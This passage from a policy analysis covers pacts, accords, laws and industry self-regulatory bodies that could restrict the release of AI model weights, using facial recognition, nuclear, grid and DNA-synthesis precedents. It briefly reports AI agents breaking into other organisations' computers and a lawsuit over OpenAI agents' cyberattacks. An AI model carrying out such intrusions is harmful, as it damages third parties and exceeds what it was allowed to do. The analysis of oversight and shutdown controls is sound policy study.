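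A standards body could do several jobs that a withholding pact would require, such as maintaining a common test and deciding when to update it. But if three closed developers wrote a standard on weights by themselves, everyone else would have reason to suspect their motives.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

Two accords followed in the autumn. In both, companies made promises alongside governments, and neither accord has a known penalty. The table draws on The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes the White House accord, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which describes the Paris call.

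| | White House accord | Paris call for AI safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | By mid-November 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Main promises | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, an independent board committee | Some independent testing, early warnings, common technical standards, shutting systems down when they go wrong |
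| Penalty for a breach | None stated | Enforcement unclear |
| Publishing weights | No rule | No rule among the reported promises |

Signatories of the White House accord promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't hack systems in unintended ways. They also promise to check the controls and report any problems to the board. The accord sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop or withhold anything.

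The phrase "training and deployment", like the word "deploy" in the Seoul commitments, leaves unclear whether publishing weights counts as deployment. If it does, an open-weight developer cannot fully keep the promise, because it cannot monitor downloaded copies. If it doesn't, the promise ends when the weights are published. The signatories seem to have assumed something like the second reading. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open sixteen days after Mark Zuckerberg signed.

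The accord relies largely on the threat of embarrassment for enforcement. It creates no new regulatory requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reported. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would help police one another, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

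There may be one legal way to enforce these commitments. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that because the companies made their promises in public, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke them. This would work best for definite promises, so a company that never hired an auditor would be a much easier case than one with weak controls. The argument doesn't currently apply to model weights, because no signatory promised anything about publishing them. It would matter a great deal if a signatory publicly promised to withhold models above a stated threshold, because that promise would be unusually easy to check.

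In December the companies agreed to a timetable. The Trump administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House statement did not mention a standard for release.

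The Paris call has fewer powerful backers. When BetaKit reported on it, Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. But Mistral had, which makes it one of the few recent texts signed by both a leading open-weight developer and the main closed ones.

The promise to shut systems down "to prevent cascading systemic risks" is awkward for Mistral, which can't switch off downloaded copies of its models. Read strictly, the promise would rule out publishing any model that might later need shutting down, which is close to a withholding rule. The signatories were more likely thinking of systems they run themselves, after a year in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. If so, the promise puts the heavier burden on hosted models, even though those are the models whose developers can intervene.

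### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the closest proposal so far to a shared numerical limit. In an essay on OpenAI's website about perplexity and intelligence, he asked developers to commit to not crossing common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wanted each limit to be lifted when developers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the essay at length.

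His main measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* positions in a test text, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, where lower values mean better prediction. If those figures are natural logarithms per token, such a model would give the right token a geometric average probability of about 50%.

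Davidmanheim objects that developers split text into tokens differently. He writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models get lower scores per token. Suppose, for illustration, that two models predict the same passage equally well and the logarithms add up to −910 for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,300 | 1,820 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.70 | 0.50 |
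| Against a limit of 0.68 | Not yet at the limit | Far past it |

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also vary with training data and methods.

The commentary also raises a more serious problem with using perplexity as the threshold for withholding weights. Perplexity measures only pre-training, so it misses whatever a model gains from later training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they were released almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit that allowed the publication of GPT-4's weights would have allowed the publication of GPT-5.2's as well. Perplexity is also measured on general text, so a model whose developer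 had filtered out dangerous biology would probably score almost the same as one that had learned it, though the filtered model would be much safer to publish.

Perplexity has one advantage for open-weight models. It reflects the underlying model, which is what a downloader would retrain, and a developer can't get under the limit by training the model to refuse. It would be a poor test on its own, but it might work as a trigger for full testing, including hostile fine-tuning, before a developer could publish any model past the limit.

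Pachocki's proposal restricts development and applies to every model a company builds, published or not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tied it to the White House accord, whose signatories had agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings are probably the easiest place for the companies to take up a rule on weights, if they want one.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Any open release past the threshold would fail that test if developers applied it to publication, but Altman and Brockman proposed it for building models and did not draw that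 conclusion.

### Amodei's turn to legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, outlined a five-part law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would bar a company, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

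Amodei's proposals on testing and pacing come closest to restricting the release of weights. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values for them.

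If "release" includes publishing weights, such a law would impose the restrictions that developers would accept voluntarily under a withholding pact. That reading fits Amodei's earlier statement that he wants safety tests for open and closed models alike. But the law would apply only to frontier companies, so it might not reach open weights at all if a developer whose best open-weight model trails the leaders by four months does not count as one.

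Amodei presents Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and they deal with model weights only by protecting them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

Amodei wants a law because of the weakest-link problem described earlier. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, and that compliance should be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

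## The 2020 halt to police facial recognition sales

Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that they would stop selling facial recognition software, or would not sell it to American police. No law required this, and there is no public sign that the companies had agreed to it. The episode is a useful test of how far competitors will hold back an AI product without an agreement, and for how long.

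### Three announcements in four days

Police use facial recognition software mainly to compare a face in one image, such as a still from a security camera, with a collection of other faces. The companies made these commitments:

- **IBM, 8 June.** Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told five members of Congress in a letter that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." IBM (2020) also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic police should use it.
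- **Amazon, 10 June.** "We're implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology," Amazon wrote. Groups such as Thorn could still use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon hoped that a year would give Congress time to write rules.
- **Microsoft, 11 June.** Its president, Brad Smith, told an online conference that the company "will not sell facial recognition to police departments in the U.S." until there was "a national law in place grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

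These commitments differed in scope. IBM stopped offering "general purpose" facial recognition software to any customer, although Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that it would support existing clients as needed. The term "general purpose" also left room for software built for a particular customer. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to customers other than police, and Microsoft excluded only police, with no end date.

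### What set it off

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest. Protests against police violence and racism spread across the United States, and Krishna mentioned Floyd's death in his letter.

Researchers had already found that the technology worked less well on some groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well IBM's software told women's faces from men's. Its error rate was almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, studied a different task, matching a face to a name. It found that the software could misidentify African-American and Asian faces up to 100 times as often as white ones, according to Government Technology.

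A gap that large matters a great deal when police search a big collection of photographs. Suppose a system wrongly matches two white strangers once in 100,000 comparisons and two Black strangers once in 1,000. If police search 10,000 photographs of people of the suspect's own race, they should expect 0.1 false matches for a white suspect and 10 for a Black one.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also tested Amazon's Rekognition on photographs of members of Congress, and the software matched 28 of them to mug shots. Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* that Amazon disputed the test. The ACLU (2021) says it began campaigning against police sales more than two years before the moratorium. According to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, investors had also pressed the company.

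The protests therefore probably explain the timing of the halt better than the underlying reasons for it. The studies and the campaign alone had not stopped Amazon's sales.

### Why no agreement was needed

The halt cost the companies little. IBM's representative told Axios that the company had made its decision over several months and had already informed customers, so the letter announced a choice made before the protests. Smith said Microsoft did not supply facial recognition to any US police department at the time. Amazon probably gave up the most, but it limited its promise to a year, and it was unclear how many agencies used Rekognition, according to Michigan Public's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020).

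The companies also benefited from stopping sales to police, which brought them praise and spared them the criticism that continuing would have brought that month from customers and employees. However, advocacy groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

This is the easy case among the games described earlier. Each company prefers restraint whatever its rivals do, so none of the three needed a promise from the others. Each announcement may still have influenced the next by making silence more awkward for the companies that had not yet spoken, and Smith praised IBM and Amazon while making his own. Antitrust law treats this kind of parallel conduct, in which companies influence one another without agreeing to anything, much more leniently than an agreement.

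Closed developers would likewise give up little by agreeing to withhold model weights, since they would withhold them anyway. The 2020 halt provides little evidence of whether an open-weight developer would give up its main way of reaching customers, because none of the three companies gave up anything comparable.

### How the promises changed

Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to expire on 10 June 2021. On 18 May the company extended it "until further notice", according to Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The service terms that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published on 11 May 2026 still included the moratorium, which had by then lasted almost six years with no rival to enforce it.

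Amazon's promise is narrower than its announcement suggested. The terms bar police departments from using Rekognition's "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations, but exempt searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that an archived copy of the terms from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium. The criminal-investigation limit first appeared in a copy from 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement.

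A separate clause in the same terms requires "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations to train their staff, have a person examine any match before acting on it, and tell the public that they use the technology. The two clauses are easiest to reconcile if some law enforcement agencies, such as federal ones, do not count as police departments.

The difference mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed Project Tyr, an FBI project using Rekognition, in its inventory of AI systems. The FBI planned to customise the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. The entry did not mention facial recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to that feature. The anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon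 of breaking its moratorium. Amazon told Computer Weekly that any suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was false, and the FBI declined to comment.

Rekognition has many features that do not involve faces, so the FBI may never have used the disputed one. But Amazon wrote the promise, narrowed it and then judged its own compliance, which outsiders could not check.

Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* covers a lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleges that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police after the moratorium began. Amazon denies breaking its promise. Amazon also did not specify in its 2020 statement whether "police" meant only American police.

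Microsoft mostly tightened its restrictions. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition and gave existing customers a year to do the same. Biometric Update reports that by May 2024 Microsoft's terms also barred police worldwide from using its Azure OpenAI Service for real-time identification on body-worn or dashboard cameras, and that the company had earlier refused a California police department's request for such a system.

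Microsoft's documentation for its face recognition service bans use "by or for U.S. police departments", but the wording became more precise in the April 2025 edition of its code of conduct, which names "a state or local police department". The change helps federal agencies by leaving them out of that clause, although another rule in the code bars any customer from identifying people by their faces without Microsoft's approval.

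### The law that did not arrive

Amazon and Microsoft both presented their restraint as a stopgap until Congress acted. In 2020 congressional Democrats proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned its use with police body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Supporters reintroduced the bill in 2021. IBM backed it in a letter from its vice president for government affairs, Padilla (2021), but none of his four reasons concerned facial recognition. The bill did not become law.

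Smith had some warning that this could happen. For two years he had been urging lawmakers to regulate the technology, and a Washington state bill that borrowed heavily from his proposals had already failed twice.

Microsoft's ban stayed in place because only a law would end it, and Congress passed none. If Congress had passed a permissive law, Microsoft could have started selling to police departments without breaking its promise. A promise that holds until a government acts can therefore last much longer than the company expected, or end sooner than its supporters would like.

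### The vendors that kept selling

On the day he joined the halt, Smith pointed out its main weakness. He said the country and its Black citizens would not be well served if responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to make a stand". Fortune (2020) connected his warning to China, where privacy concerns carried less weight, but specialist vendors that already sold to American police were more immediate competitors.

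Clearview AI, an American start-up that matches photographs against billions of images collected from the web, did not join the halt. Neither did NEC, a Japanese electronics company, or Idemia, a French identity technology company. Selling to police was at most a small part of Microsoft's or Amazon's business, whereas Clearview was built around it.

Data on police use before and after the halt are poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and reported in 2021 that 20 had owned or used facial recognition systems. The survey mainly covered the period before the halt. Clearview had claimed by early 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the previous year, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches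 for US police. Both figures are the company's own and they measure different things, so they cannot show whether police use rose or fell, but they do show that police could still buy the technology.

Nobody has published the market shares needed to estimate the halt's effect. As a hypothetical example, if the companies that withdrew had supplied 20% of police searches, and three-quarters of those searches moved to other vendors, total use would fall by 5%. Error rates might improve or worsen, depending on which software replaced Rekognition. When Amazon extended its halt, the ACLU asked governments to end police use of the technology "regardless which company is selling it".

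### How the case compares with model weights

| | Police facial recognition | Weights above a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Three large companies held back, while several specialists kept selling | A few developers near the frontier, and more open-weight developers some months behind |
| Substitutes | Police could move to another vendor, with a new contract and some delay | One published model of equal ability is enough for every user who can run it |
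| Visibility of a breach | Low, since contracts and the features a customer uses are rarely public | High for the release itself, low for the test results that should have prevented it |
| Reversibility | The vendor can end the contract or switch off access | The developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies |
| End condition | None for IBM, one year and then "until further notice" for Amazon, a federal law for Microsoft | The parties would have to agree on one |
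| Legal exposure | Low, because each company announced its own policy | Higher, because competitors would be promising one another to keep a product off the market |

A police force that lost Rekognition had to find a new supplier, negotiate a price and train its staff, and some forces may not have bothered. Restraint by a few vendors could therefore reduce use a little even though others kept selling. Partial participation achieves much less with model weights because of the weakest-link problem described earlier. Chinese and other open-weight developers that stay outside an agreement would keep supplying customers, as Clearview did, but those customers could copy the product for free.

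### What carries over

The most useful lesson for a pact on weights may be that a company can narrow its promise through how it reads the wording. Amazon's promise at first covered police use of its facial recognition technology, but it shrank to one feature, one type of agency and one purpose. Similarly, a developer that had promised not to publish a model's weights could publish a smaller model trained on the original's outputs, or give the weights to many "research partners" who could pass them on. A joint agreement would at least give the other parties a say in how to interpret the promise, which Amazon's critics did not have.

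The case also shows that companies can keep a voluntary promise for years when it costs them little. Amazon and Microsoft have both kept some form of restriction long after the protests, with no formal agreement between them and no penalty for breaking it. This does not show that developers would do the same with weights, because an open-weight developer gives up more with each model it holds back, and its competitors gain the users it turns away.

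The timing of the 2020 halt would be its worst feature to copy in an agreement on model weights. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition nearly four years after releasing it. The pause came late for anyone whom police had already misidentified, but it could still prevent future searches because the software ran on Amazon's servers. If a developer published dangerous weights and stopped after four years of criticism, every downloaded copy would remain usable, and the developer could prevent only future releases.

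In 2020 the companies could wait for public pressure before acting, because they could later stop sales that proved to be a mistake. Developers of open-weight models cannot wait, because they cannot recall weights after releasing them. A rule on weights therefore has to take effect before a scandal creates pressure for it, when the case for restraint rests on test results that few people understand.

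Withholding weights can be reversed, unlike publishing them, so a developer could follow Amazon's example and promise restraint for one year at a time. Open-weight developers might be more willing to make a short, renewable promise than a permanent one, provided the pact settled how to renew it. The renewal terms matter because a known final date weakens the incentive to cooperate, as the earlier discussion of repeated games showed.

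Disputes over breaches of an agreement to withhold weights would also be about a different question. Four years after Amazon's announcement, outsiders could not establish whether the FBI was using the forbidden feature. Publication of weights is easy to see, so the dispute would be about whether the model was above the threshold. A company acting alone can decide that in its own favour, as Amazon did when it decided what its moratorium covered.

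## Self-regulatory bodies that can punish members

Amazon decided for itself whether it was keeping its promise on facial recognition, and each company that signed the Seoul commitments judges its own compliance. Some industries have given that job to a common body. Such a body can make a pledge binding if companies cannot easily stay out of it and if it can inspect them, settle disputes and punish breaches. It usually also needs a government that will step in when it fails.

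The five bodies below have these powers to very different degrees. The row on chemicals describes the 1990s, the period researchers have studied most.

| Body | What keeps companies in | Who inspects | Heaviest sanction | Government behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (US stockbrokers) | Federal law | Its own examiners | Expulsion, which ends the business | Approves rules, reviews rulings |
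| INPO (US nuclear plants) | Insurance | Its staff and engineers from other plants | Poor rating, higher premiums | Can shut a plant |
| NERC (electricity grid) | Federal law since 2005 | Regional bodies | Daily fines | Approves standards, reviews fines |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Trade association membership | Nobody outside the company | None in practice | None for the programme itself |
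| IGSC (synthetic DNA) | Reputation | Nobody with power to punish | Loss of membership | Little law in most countries |

### Brokers who cannot leave

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private corporation that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules. FINRA examines its members' books. When its staff bring a case, a hearing officer decides it, usually with two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a second FINRA panel, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

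Between 2020 and 2024 FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people from the industry, according to the yearly figures in its *Key Statistics*. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it expels roughly one in a thousand each year. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which uses a different counting method, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024, while fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose 77% to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

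These penalties do not remove everyone they should. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA's overall effect is unknown because nobody can observe the same market without it. However, its record does show that an industry body can exclude firms and individuals for decades if the law makes membership a condition of doing business.

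### The insurance chain behind nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. No law requires operators to join, but all of them are members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for on-site cleanup after an accident, and the industry's mutual insurer makes INPO membership a condition of cover.

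About every two years, an INPO team of roughly twenty people, including engineers on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks at a plant and rates it from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but utility chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, and the insurer considers them when setting premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a damning assessment of its management, and the utility's two top executives left within months. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that INPO's authority depended on the NRC's presence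 in the background. The book's title refers to the other source of INPO's power, the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could close all of them.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. INPO's inspections also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

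### Electricity before and after 2005

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the best example of an organisation whose standards were voluntary at first and later became compulsory. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a major blackout in 1965, and for decades it relied on peer pressure. On 14 August 2003, untrimmed trees and a failed alarm system at an Ohio utility set off a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's standards. NERC had no power to fine the violators, and the task force recommended making the standards compulsory.

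Congress did so in 2005. NERC now writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and can send them back or order work on a new one. Since 2007 every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid has had to comply, whether or not it is a NERC member. Fines could initially reach $1 million per violation per day, and the ceiling has since risen with inflation.

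No North American blackout matched the one in 2003 over the next two decades, but this is weak evidence that mandatory standards work, since blackouts of that size were also rare when the standards were voluntary. It is clearer that NERC made rules slowly. After a freeze in 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, staff at FERC and NERC recommended protecting equipment against the cold, but NERC did not make this mandatory. Another freeze in 2021 cut power to millions of Texans, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Compulsory cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023. Industry representatives vote on NERC's standards, and a body that set a capability threshold for AI models in the same way would probably always lag behind the technology.

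### Chemical makers without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988, but companies assessed their own progress and the association did not expel members for falling short.

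King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the emissions of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those of other American chemical companies. They used the government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, adjusting for plant size and type of chemical business. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong, and members did not improve faster than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements.

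The study is limited because companies report their own releases to the register, and non-members may have learned from the codes too, which would hide part of the programme's effect. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a similar conclusion, estimating that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-member plants. Neither study covers the period since the association began requiring outside certification.

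Among the five bodies, Responsible Care in this period most resembles the current AI pledges. It had public codes, self-assessment and many signatories. A withholding pledge differs in that a breach is easier to detect, because anyone can see a published model, whereas King and Lenox needed ten years of data to see the chemical companies' failure.

### DNA makers and the sellers outside

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is the closest to a withholding agreement in what it covers. Companies that make DNA to order founded it in 2009 so that nobody could simply buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. Members compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse orders they cannot clear.

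The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity. This is hard to check because the market has many small suppliers and laboratories can buy machines to make DNA themselves. Non-members don't have to screen anything, which saves them money and time. A buyer whom members refuse can go to a non-member, as police could go to Clearview for facial recognition.

Consortium members miss some dangerous orders too. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36, including consortium members, shipped them. The consortium has no inspectors who might have found the problem earlier.

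The US government tried to influence the non-members through their customers. A 2024 White House framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. Privately funded buyers could still use suppliers that don't, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework.

### California's auditors

No self-regulatory body exists that can punish AI developers for releasing model weights. California has begun to regulate AI auditors, who might carry out inspections for such a body. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, with OpenAI's support, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws, arguing that they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

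California's AB 1405 covers everyone who audits AI companies for compliance with state law. Auditors will have to register, and may not audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgement. The state can remove violators from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, according to the legislature's digest of the law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

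SB 813 creates a voluntary higher rank, the "independent verification organization", for auditors who show the state that they can assess a model's risks. A company may pay its verifier market rates, but the amount may not depend on the result. The state can suspend or end the verifier's status for conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or misleading reports. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

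Neither law restricts the release of model weights. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before releasing a model. The nearest thing to an incentive is a clause that makes an audit done to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The laws could still matter indirectly. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53, the California law described earlier, has government bodies verify developers' claims about their safety practices. If a large developer promised in its published framework to withhold weights above a stated threshold, a registered auditor could check that promise. The state could fine the company for breaking it, but the company could also remove the promise from its framework.

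California has considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required a yearly outside audit. Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a risky setting. An earlier draft of SB 813 was also broader than the final law, which covers only controls that state law requires. According to the California Assembly analysis, that draft counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as an audit, which might have covered a shared threshold that the industry had written itself.

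On 18 September the governor brought the deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register. In the order, the governor also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside the laboratories and on a "kill switch" for frontier models.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes advice from November that the state, not the companies, should set minimum standards and that independent testing should be compulsory during training, development and deployment. The report also proposes a power to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals are not binding until the legislature acts, and that a developer could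 ask a court to suspend a shutdown order.

A shutdown order would be useless against downloaded weights, but another recommendation might restrict release without mentioning it. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. No developer could demonstrate that for a model whose weights it had published, so applying the requirement to open-weight models would amount to a ban on publishing large ones, including those well below any danger threshold. Legislators would need to decide openly whether to impose such a ban, and to set a threshold if they wanted one.

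### A body for weight release

FINRA can stop a broker from continuing to trade, and NERC can fine a utility for each day it leaves a fault unrepaired. A developer that publishes weights above the capability threshold completes its breach within hours, so an AI industry body would have to do most of its work before release. It would also need to hold the penalty in advance, for example as a deposit from each member.

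The most reliable way to compel membership is a statute that forbids any company to publish the weights of a model above a certain size until a recognised body has tested it. NERC is a better precedent than FINRA because the duty would come from publishing a large model, so a developer could not escape it by resigning from the body.

Nuclear insurance is not a good model for regulating AI developers without a statute. A utility needs insurance because an accident would destroy its own plant, and the NRC requires it in any case. A developer loses no property when a stranger misuses its model, and a victim would find it hard to trace an attack to one company's weights. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's agents, but OpenAI was running those agents itself. Insurers would have little to charge for until a law made developers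 liable for what others do with published weights or required them to carry insurance.

Governments and cloud companies could supply some of the pressure by dealing only with certified developers, much as the 2024 US framework on DNA synthesis screening steered research money towards suppliers that screen. This would work on a company that also sells hosted models, but it would do little to a developer funded by investors or a state.

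INPO can borrow engineers from one utility to inspect another because most utilities had regional monopolies and did not compete. An OpenAI engineer with access to an unreleased Meta model would learn commercial secrets, so the inspectors should come from independent organisations like those in SB 813. Even independent inspectors could be influenced by the developers that pay them. Rif Saurous, of METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The state's report suggests that officials could assign evaluators to companies. The release body could do the same, so that no developer chose its own evaluator, and pay the evaluators from a common fund.

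Competitors would still know useful things about how to test. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups that include engineers from rival AI companies, and these groups might be able to write the common test under official supervision.

The duty to withhold a model's weights should begin when training ends and last until the self-regulatory body certifies that the model is below the capability threshold, so a developer that skipped the test would remain bound. Disputes would go to outside judges with a short deadline, as suggested earlier for the threshold itself.

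**Punishing.** A bond is money that the developer deposits beforehand and loses if it breaks the rule. Let *G* be what a developer gains by publishing above the line, *q* the chance that the body proves the breach and keeps the money, and *B* the size of the bond. As with the fine discussed earlier, what counts is the expected loss, so the bond deters publication if

q × B > G

If publishing is worth $300 million to the developer and *q* is 60%, the bond must exceed $500 million. At 5% a year, tying up that money would cost the developer $25 million annually, which is trivial for the largest laboratories but perhaps enough to bankrupt a start-up. A surety company could guarantee the sum for a smaller yearly fee and recover the money from the developer after a breach. It would also have a reason to look at the test results before agreeing. Ordinary insurance would defeat the purpose because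 it would pay the penalty without recovering the money from the developer.

Publishing the weights makes *q* easier to raise, because the body can then retest the model without the developer's help, including after hostile fine-tuning, and compare the results with what the developer reported. If that raised *q* to 90%, a bond of about $335 million would be enough. The retest should use the tools and budget that the rules specified on the release date. Otherwise a developer could lose its bond because somebody later invented a better way to use the model.

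A bond of this size matches the developer's gain from releasing the weights, regardless of the damage a release could cause. California law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage from a single event, and the bond might cover a third of that. The bond is meant to prevent the release, and victims would need another source of compensation.

The possible sanctions affect developers very differently:

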